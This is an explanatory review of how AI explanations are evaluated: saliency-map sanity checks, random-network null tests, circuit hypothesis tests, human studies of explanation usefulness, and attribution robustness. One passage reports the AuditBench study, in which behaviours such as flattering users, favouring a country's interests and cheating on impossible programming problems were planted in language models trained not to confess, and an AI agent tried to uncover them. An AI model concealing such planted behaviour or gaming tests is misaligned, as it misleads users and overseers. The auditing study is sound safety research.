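Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, brought this kind of test to saliency maps, the heatmaps that attribution methods make for image classifiers. Their main test has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the heatmap again.
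3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

If the heatmap hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it reveals little about what the network learned. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorize these labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stay the same after the shuffle, they don't depend on the link between scans and diagnoses.

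The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values along the way, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value zero, so they score zero whatever the network's weights are. The digit therefore stands out, and a viewer could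 easily mistake this for an explanation.

### Were the checks fair?

Some apparent failures came from ignoring the signs of the attribution scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the comparison keeps the signs.

Another complaint is that some images make the test uninformative. When an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, but a heatmap for a random network may do so too because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore introduced tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso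 determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example heatmaps, the kind of visual evidence that Adebayo and colleagues warned about. But they knew which object mattered, so a wrong heatmap would have been obvious. The result shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs, where people would normally use it. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they suspect that a carefully designed check is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

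Binder and colleagues object to using the checks to rank methods. The checks give high scores to heatmaps that change a lot, so a method that ignored the network and produced a fresh random pattern each time would get close to the best possible score. The plain gradient is noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain why it scored so well.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing the upper layers leaves part of the network's behavior intact. If the lower layers hardly respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes as much as the stronger one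 is only about 3%, according to a theorem in the paper. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in such a network, its scores for 1,000 kinds of object remained clearly correlated with the originals.

In a deletion test that covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, though it did worse in the sanity checks. This is weak support for guided backpropagation, because deletion tests have their own faults and a heatmap of an object's edges might do well on them without reflecting the particular network. Binder and colleagues conclude that sanity checks should only be scored as pass or fail.

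Failing a sanity check is serious if the correct heatmap should have changed, but passing one rules out very little. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient × input whose heatmap goes almost blank when any layer is randomized. This fixes the fault that the checks exposed, but passing them is not evidence that the heatmap for the trained network highlights the right pixels.

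### Readable features in random language models

Sparse autoencoders often produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. To grade the description, a model reads passages with some words marked and uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on those words. A high grade means the description predicts the feature's activity well.

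Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models and to several random versions, and graded 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the grades for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions received worse grades.

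As a control, they replaced each word in the trained model's input with fresh random noise, so the same word looked different every time it appeared. The grades fell almost to chance. The grading can therefore detect meaningless input, but it could not reliably distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

Features from random networks tended to respond to only one word or a few, in both early and late layers, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and the description would be true and earn a high grade. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may be faithfully describing the little that a random network does, which is to pass on structure already present in the text.

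Heap and colleagues suggest measuring this spread as a rough sign of how abstract a feature is. The measure separates trained networks from random ones, but the spread was also high in the noise control, where the features meant nothing. A researcher would need to show that a feature is both readable and not tied to particular words.

Heap and colleagues cite two comparisons that went better for autoencoders. In a study by Bricken and others, similar grades did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. In another, by Karvonen and others, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess-playing network than in a random one. Heap and colleagues' result undermines the average grade as evidence, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training. Anyone who reports such a grade should also report the grade for a random network.

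### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. A null model is a comparison system, such as the same network with random weights, that lacks the mechanism the researchers are looking for. They score the explanation of the trained network, for example by a probe's accuracy, then run the whole method again on $B$ null models and compute

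$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If 2 of 20 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 3/21, or 0.14. If none does, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, the smallest value possible with 20 random networks and just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, the smallest possible value is 0.0099.

The formula adds 1 to both numbers to include the trained network in the group. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so it would come first by chance 1 time in 21.

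The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models each.

Probes used BERT's activity on 1,000 sentences from film reviews to predict whether each sentence was positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions of BERT. The above-chance accuracy, which a researcher might have reported as a discovery, was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. This doesn't prove that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because its advantage over the random versions grew in the later layers, and a larger sample or a better probe might confirm that advantage.

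Probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random versions, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over a simple guess. The other layers also contain this information, since a word's identity often reveals its part of speech, but the test measures how much the trained layers add.

Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activity on their names. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each word or piece of a word, and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning that they accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the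 end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. That gap is too large to be luck, but the improvement in $R^2$ can still be small because the random networks' scores varied so little. Much of the information about location was already in the embeddings.

Testing every layer raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. The version of BERT used here has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a $p$ of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 null models, more than twice as many as these experiments used.

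### Which null model, and how much it proves

The meaning of a good score depends on what the null model removes. If the null models in the experiment on places had used random embeddings too, a good score would have shown only that training had put geography somewhere in the network, perhaps entirely in the embeddings.

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training make any difference? |
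| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add to what the embeddings contain? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe score this well with no real pattern to learn? |
| Partly trained network | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| Activity rotated at random | Do the individual neurons matter, or only the activity as a whole? |

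The wrong comparison can make the test useless. A rotation mixes the neurons together without losing information, so an ordinary linear probe can undo it and get the same accuracy as before. Every null score would then tie with the real one, and $p$ would always be 1. But the same rotation is a sensible comparison for the claim that one particular neuron detects place names.

These tests need not cost much. Most of them require no retraining, and some take a single run of the network or less.

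*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that outperforming a random network is only a minimal test, even with the right null model. Training changes a network in so many ways that many measurements will come out differently afterwards. A probe might score higher on the trained network than on any random one by reading a property that the trained network contains but never uses. If a bank showed that its explanations scored better than explanations of random networks, an applicant would know that they had something to do with the model, but not whether they gave the right reason for her refusal.

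Lee and colleagues describe a higher standard for explanations used to repair a model. The proposed cause should be a stable part of the network, and changing it should have an effect that the researcher predicted. They argue that many current findings fall short because changing one feature often affects several behaviors, or affects the intended behavior on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case they cite, a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

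### Testing circuits

Researchers can use stricter comparisons for circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. One was supposed to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. To run this circuit by itself, they replaced the signals from the rest of the network with those it produces for a similar sentence in which the first year is 1901, so that the number no longer needs to be above 73.

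They set three demanding tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, so each should beat the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** Without the circuit, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task, so its scores should be statistically unrelated to the whole model's.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections that the researchers add at random.

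| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that researchers built into a model by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing documentation for code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (working out who receives something) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the example about years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

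The hand-built circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests, but none of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed all three. For two of those four, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Each test treats the circuit as good unless the data show otherwise, so a bad circuit can pass if there is too little data. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model did better on each input. A circuit that did far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass, although it would describe the model poorly.

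Shi and colleagues also propose a more lenient test that puts the burden of proof on the circuit. It asks whether the circuit matches the model's behavior better than, say, 90% of random circuits. A circuit that beats only 90% of them has about a 0.5% chance of beating 50 out of 50, so beating all 50 would be strong evidence that its true rate is higher than 90%. The discovered circuits were far from random parts of the network. But random circuits often lack something essential to the task, and beating one that does is about as informative as beating a random network. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing better random circuits, such as larger ones, so readers need to know which kind they used.

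## Usefulness: whether explanations help people decide

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Most explanation methods are said to benefit people, and only evidence from people can support that claim.

Studies of explanations measure at least three outcomes. Suppose a bank shows its loan officers SHAP scores beside the model's output. A researcher could ask whether the officers like the explanations, test whether they can predict what the model will do with other applications, or check whether they make better lending decisions. Officers might like an explanation they have misread. They might also learn to predict every output of the model without being able to tell which ones are wrong.

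It is easiest to measure whether people like an explanation. Practitioners who told Moshkovitz and colleagues that explanations had helped them were reporting this kind of impression. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies in which results for trust, understanding and task performance were often inconsistent, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

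### How many papers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted the explainable AI papers that involve people at all. Working with a librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers, for terms such as "explainable AI" and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "end-user test" or "user interview". The researchers set aside 16 as off topic and scored the rest by hand, with three people checking each paper. They found some kind of human study in 128 papers, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

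The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search left out the phrase "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment, and did not cover the body of the papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%. But the reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues both found a larger share.

On closer reading, 109 of the 237 relevant papers had no human study, even though their abstracts used one of the phrases. Of the 128 that had one, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether the output was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors.

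### Do people decide better?

One of the most favorable recent results comes from a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older language model.

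| Advice from GPT-4 | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses with brief reasons | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The fairest test of the explanation is to compare it with the diagnosis alone. The step-by-step group did 7.2 points better than the group that saw only the diagnosis, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

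But that group also had better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left out some of the cases where the advice made the most difference.

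Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but the evidence is mixed. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed the advice 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis (31%). Those who saw the list of five followed its top suggestion 80% of the time. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups.

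Other studies of specialists have found smaller gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation, with melanomas and harmless spots weighted equally. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, rates only eight of the studies it covers (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

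Explanations can also change what people do without making them more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations from a language model made people rely more on its predictions and take longer to decide, but did not improve their average accuracy. People who saw only the predictions already relied more on the correct ones than on the wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered puzzles after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. After the explanation, their accuracy was still 33.7% when the AI was wrong, and it fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when the AI was right. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation leads people to trust bad advice.

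A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others combined 370 results from 74 studies. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and explanations did not change this.

### Placebo explanations

An experiment on explanations needs an equivalent of the placebo in a drug trial. Any extra text or highlighting may change how people behave, just as people may feel better after taking any pill.

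Shymanski and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles. They recruited online workers who knew the rules and gave them up to ten practice puzzles. After a wrong move, an assistant recommended the best move. Some workers got only the recommendation. Others also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or a real one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help. The scores below are higher when people needed fewer moves and less time.

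| Explanation | Practice, with the assistant | Test, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Real | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the workers given empty explanations did significantly better than those given none. A researcher who ran only that comparison would have concluded that the empty explanations worked. In the test, the workers who had seen real explanations did significantly better than those who had seen empty ones, so the content of the explanations mattered once the workers were on their own.

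The experiment has weaknesses. In the test, the difference between real explanations and no explanations was not significant, and only 70 people remained in the data after the researchers removed unfinished, slow and careless attempts. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected any explanation to raise satisfaction, but their groups gave similar ratings. With only a survey, the researchers would therefore have missed the difference between the real explanations and the empty ones. The radiologists also found the advice about equally helpful in every format, although their accuracy differed.

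Much of an explanation's apparent benefit can be a placebo effect. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, highlighting words according to LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlights as a control, LIME would have seemed responsible for the entire 10-point gain.

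### Can investigators find a planted flaw?

Researchers can test whether explanations help developers and auditors by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether people find it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the researchers put every dog in a set of training images in front of a bamboo forest, so that a classifier could learn the background instead of the dog. Participants looked at heatmaps and rated whether the model was ready to sell. Their ratings of the flawed model varied widely.

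*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a larger test, in which 1,000 people tried to identify hidden triggers in an image classifier. Each person looked at the output of interpretability tools and chose from eight options. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) gives 49% as the success rate to beat from that work. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the tools helped, but people still missed about half of the triggers.

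In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models, with an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and sometimes had an extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

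With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had another language model write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. A tool that altered internal activity to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the model's answers often described faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone.

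Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. An evaluation of the features alone might have counted this as a success.

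A stronger agent or a human expert might have used the same evidence better. In an earlier contest that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams found a planted flaw. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training. Even so, this kind of test improves on most user studies because the right answer is known and the baseline is an investigator who already has an ordinary chat window.

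### A framework from decision theory

When explanations fail to improve decisions, the explanations may be bad, or the task may have left nothing for them to improve. Guo and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart. They start by describing the decision in four parts, which for a loan officer could be:

- The actions are to lend or to refuse.
- The state is the unknown fact that determines which action is right, here whether the applicant would repay.
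- The score is 1 for lending to someone who would repay or refusing someone who would not, and 0 otherwise.
- The signal is what the officer sees before deciding, such as the application, the model's output and perhaps an explanation.

Now imagine an ideal agent that knows how often each state occurs with each signal and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. If $u(a,s)$ is the score for action $a$ in state $s$, its average score with signal $V$ is

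$$R_V = E_v\Big[\max_a E\big[u(a,s) \mid V=v\big]\Big].$$

Nobody who sees only the same signal can do better on average. Without a signal, the agent has to take the same action every time, so its best average score is $R_\varnothing = \max_a E[u(a,s)]$.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent who has the features $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ gains nothing from an explanation $Z$ calculated from them:

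$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

SHAP's scores for the refused applicant, −0.25 and +0.10, depend only on her low income, her clean record and how the model works. An ideal agent who knows her income and record already knows how often people like her repay, so the scores add no information about her.

Real officers may overlook a late payment or misjudge how much it matters, and an explanation might draw their attention to it. Anyone who expects an attribution to help is therefore assuming that people use the features imperfectly. This is usually a safe assumption, and researchers can measure how much people miss.

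Guo and colleagues define three values to answer it.

- The *theoretic value* is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the most that information about individual cases could add. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation method.
- The *human-complementary value* is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It is the part of the useful information that those decisions don't already reflect.
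- The *behavioral value* is the change in people's actual average score when they receive the explanation, ideally measured in a randomized experiment.

### A worked example

Suppose 70% of a bank's applicants would repay. The best fixed action is to lend to everyone, which scores 0.70. An ideal agent with the application data would score 0.90. The bank's officers score 0.80 when they see the application and the model's output, and 0.82 when they also see an explanation.

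| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | 0.90 − 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Human-complementary | 0.90 − 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Behavioral | 0.82 − 0.80 | 0.02 |

The 0.80 in the second row is the score of an ideal agent that sees only the officers' decisions. In other tasks, such an agent could beat the officers by correcting their consistent mistakes. Here it can do no better than copy them (0.80), because its only other options are to lend to everyone (0.70), refuse everyone (0.30), or do the opposite of what the officers do (0.20).

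The explanation closed a fifth of the gap between the officers' score and the best possible score. In 1,000 applications, it led to 20 more correct decisions, and better use of the same data could produce another 80. If the officers had started at 0.88, the same improvement of 0.02 would have closed the gap completely.

An effect of this size is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true rise from 0.80 to 0.82 at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would need about 6,000 independent decisions in each group. The radiology experiment had 2,020 decisions in total across four groups.

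The best possible score, 0.90 in the invented example, is also hard to know for real data. For complex data such as X-rays, Guo and colleagues group similar cases together and estimate the best score from the groups, so the estimate depends partly on the grouping. A doctor who has talked to the patient may also know things that are not in the data, and so could score above the supposed maximum.

### Was there room to improve?

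Defenders of explanations can reply that a null result may reflect the task. This seems right in one case that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, where people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, with four kinds of explanation. The explanations contained almost no useful information missing from the participants' own judgments, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. By contrast, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews by themselves, which left more room for help.

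This is a good reason not to conclude from one failed experiment that a method is useless, but it doesn't support the claim that the method is useful. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking that the task leaves room for improvement, and then that the intended users are missing something, before running an experiment with explanations.

### Explanations as a way to learn

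People may need time to learn when an explanation signals good advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 decisions, and never told participants the correct answers. Only ten studies told any group the answers as they went.

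Berger and colleagues compared each human–AI team with the better of the person and the AI alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Teams given both explanations and feedback did better by 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so comparing teams with and without it also means comparing different studies. The idea that feedback helps is promising but still needs an experimental test.

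Useful feedback is also scarce in some of the settings where people most want explanations. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Appeals and respect

An explanation may be meant for the refused applicant instead of the officer. She has to decide whether to accept the refusal, appeal, or change something and apply again. The framework can describe this decision too, and a researcher could test whether applicants who receive explanations get more wrongful refusals overturned.

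The bank and the applicant want different things. In another post, Hullman describes a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who distinguished settings where everyone wants an accurate explanation from those where the party providing it does not. A bank has little reason to reveal exactly what would change its decision. Because methods such as SHAP and LIME give different answers, the bank can choose an explanation that is faithful in some sense but still hides important information. Someone other than the bank would therefore need to check explanations used for appeals.

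Others value explanations as a form of respect. A reader of Hullman's first post imagined an AI counselor that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. The counselor's explanation is that the department mistreats women. Knowing this, she might enroll out of indignation. She would then do worse by the counselor's measure, but she would be acting on values that the measure left out. Hullman agreed that explanations can have value when the decision problem misses something people care about. This is a reason to choose the score carefully, but it doesn't justify an inaccurate explanation, since the student can act on her values only if the department really mistreats women.

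### The defense of explanations in medicine

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies to seven criticisms of explanations of medical AI. The most important criticism is that hospitals should judge an AI tool as they judge a drug, by a randomized trial. Critics argue that doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, so software shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

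Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but they think hospitals need both. Trials are slow and expensive, and often don't reflect ordinary practice. An explanation might expose a medically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Explanations of a model's outputs may also help clinicians notice when it becomes unreliable because its input data have changed, or when it works badly for some groups of patients. Cinà and colleagues compare AI to X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate. They also worry that clinicians who can't question a machine's decisions will end up merely carrying them out.

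These are sensible aims, but the case for them rests more on argument than on experiments. Suppose a clinician tries to catch errors by looking for implausible reasons. In the earlier example of a marker diluted by drinking water, she would see the diagnosis attributed mostly to water intake, and she might overrule a model that was right. Cinà and colleagues recommend training users, which would probably help, but someone would still have to measure whether trained clinicians catch more faults with explanations than without them.

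Clinicians may also need reasons before they will use a tool at all. Another of Hullman's readers pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis can rationally avoid a black box, even one that is more accurate than the average expert. If radiologists are right 80% of the time alone and 86% with a tool, but only half use it, their average accuracy is 83%. If explanations reduced accuracy with the tool to 85% but persuaded nine in ten radiologists to use it, the average would rise to 84.5%. An experiment that makes everyone use the tool would miss this benefit.

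It is unclear whether explanations help people decide. A commenter on Hullman's other post, who had studied how acute care clinicians use decision software, had not yet met one who found SHAP values useful under time pressure. In the commenter's experience, people stop using most such additions after a month or two.

### What a claim of usefulness must show

If a company tells a hospital that its explanations help radiologists make better diagnoses, it should first show that radiologists who see only the AI's diagnosis still make mistakes that the available data could prevent. It should then randomly assign the kind of radiologists who would use the product to see the diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with the real explanation, or the diagnosis with a placebo. For a heatmap, the placebo could highlight a region of similar size and shape in a random position. The AI's diagnoses should be the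 same in every group, so that the effect of better diagnoses isn't mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

The main result should be the accuracy of the radiologists' final diagnoses, reported separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, along with how long the diagnoses took. Satisfaction can be a secondary result. The company should also report how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved, and how uncertain that figure is.

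Testing a different claim requires measuring a different outcome. If the company says that explanations encourage radiologists to use the tool, the experiment must let radiologists refuse it and include the patients of those who refuse in the results. If the company says that explanations help radiologists notice when the model has stopped working, some of the radiologists need to work with a model that has stopped working.

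## Robustness: when an explanation changes and the prediction does not

Suppose a hospital scans a patient's chest twice within a minute. The AI gives the same diagnosis both times, but the heatmap highlights the left lung for one scan and the right lung for the other. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy has reason to distrust both heatmaps, even if each would look convincing by itself.

An explanation's robustness is how little it changes when we change something that should not matter. That could be the input (as with the two scans), the settings of the explanation method, or the choice of method. An explanation can be robust to one of these changes and not to the others, so "robust" means little unless we say what we varied. Explanations also vary when a method draws new random samples or when someone retrains the model, but error bars are the right way to report that variation.

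### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed what is now the usual measure for changes to the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores that explains input $x$, the double bars denote distance, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the neighborhood. Suppose moving an input by 0.01 changes its scores from $(0.4, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.5)$. The scores have moved by $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$, so the ratio of the two distances is $0.5/0.01=50$. $L$ is the largest such ratio in the neighborhood, and a lower value means a more stable explanation.

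No value of $L$ is good in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons can mislead, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies $L$ by ten without changing which features look important. A search for the largest ratio can also miss the worst point and underestimate $L$.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and report max-sensitivity, the largest change in the scores within a given distance of the input. It stays finite even where the explanation jumps. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists other measures that divide by the change in the model's internal activity or output, which fits the idea that an explanation should change only as much as the model does.

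### The first experiments

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and slightly raised or lowered every pixel at random. The network gave each photograph the same label, with nearly the same confidence. But on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels scored as most important were still in the top 1,000. This was true of all three explanation methods they tested: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on a photograph with its activity on a reference image.

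Random noise changed the heatmaps' appearance less than the 30% figure suggests. It scrambled small areas but left the overall shape much the same. Changes that the researchers designed to disturb the explanation altered the heatmaps far more, still without changing the predicted label. One moved the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it.

A gradient measures the slope of the model's output, and if the output surface is rippled, the slope can change a lot while the output hardly changes. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so input noise can't affect it. In a deep network with thousands of inputs, tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the slope.

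An explanation can even change when the picture stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then copied the network for pixels running from −1 to 0 and adjusted some constants to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights, gave the same output for every digit and were right 98.3% of the time.

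The same shift is easy to follow in a model with a single pixel, which here is white.

| | White coded as 1 | White coded as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2x + 1 | 2x + 3 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with black | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with zero | 2 | 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in their digit networks. They concluded that a change in coding should affect an explanation only if it affects the model. But zero means black in the original coding and white in the new one, so the two numbers in the last row are measured against different references, and neither is wrong. A user who sees only the heatmap may not know which reference image the software used, and so may misread it.

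Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby input that most changed the explanation, instead of adding random noise. LIME and SHAP were stable on a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighboring inputs on a small neural network. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a nearly identical image that changed a large network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient heatmap looked very different. Methods that query the model with altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods. Some of LIME's instability may have come from choosing those altered inputs at random.

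### Results on language models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, ran a similar test on models that sort texts by sentiment or topic. To explain a prediction, they deleted each word in turn and measured how far the model's confidence fell. They then edited the text, for example by adding typos, removing words or translating it into German and back, and checked whether the most important word stayed the same. They compared 64,800 pairs of texts.

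| Model | Top word changed | Top word changed, counting only cases with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (0.11 billion weights) | 47.5% | 47.1% |
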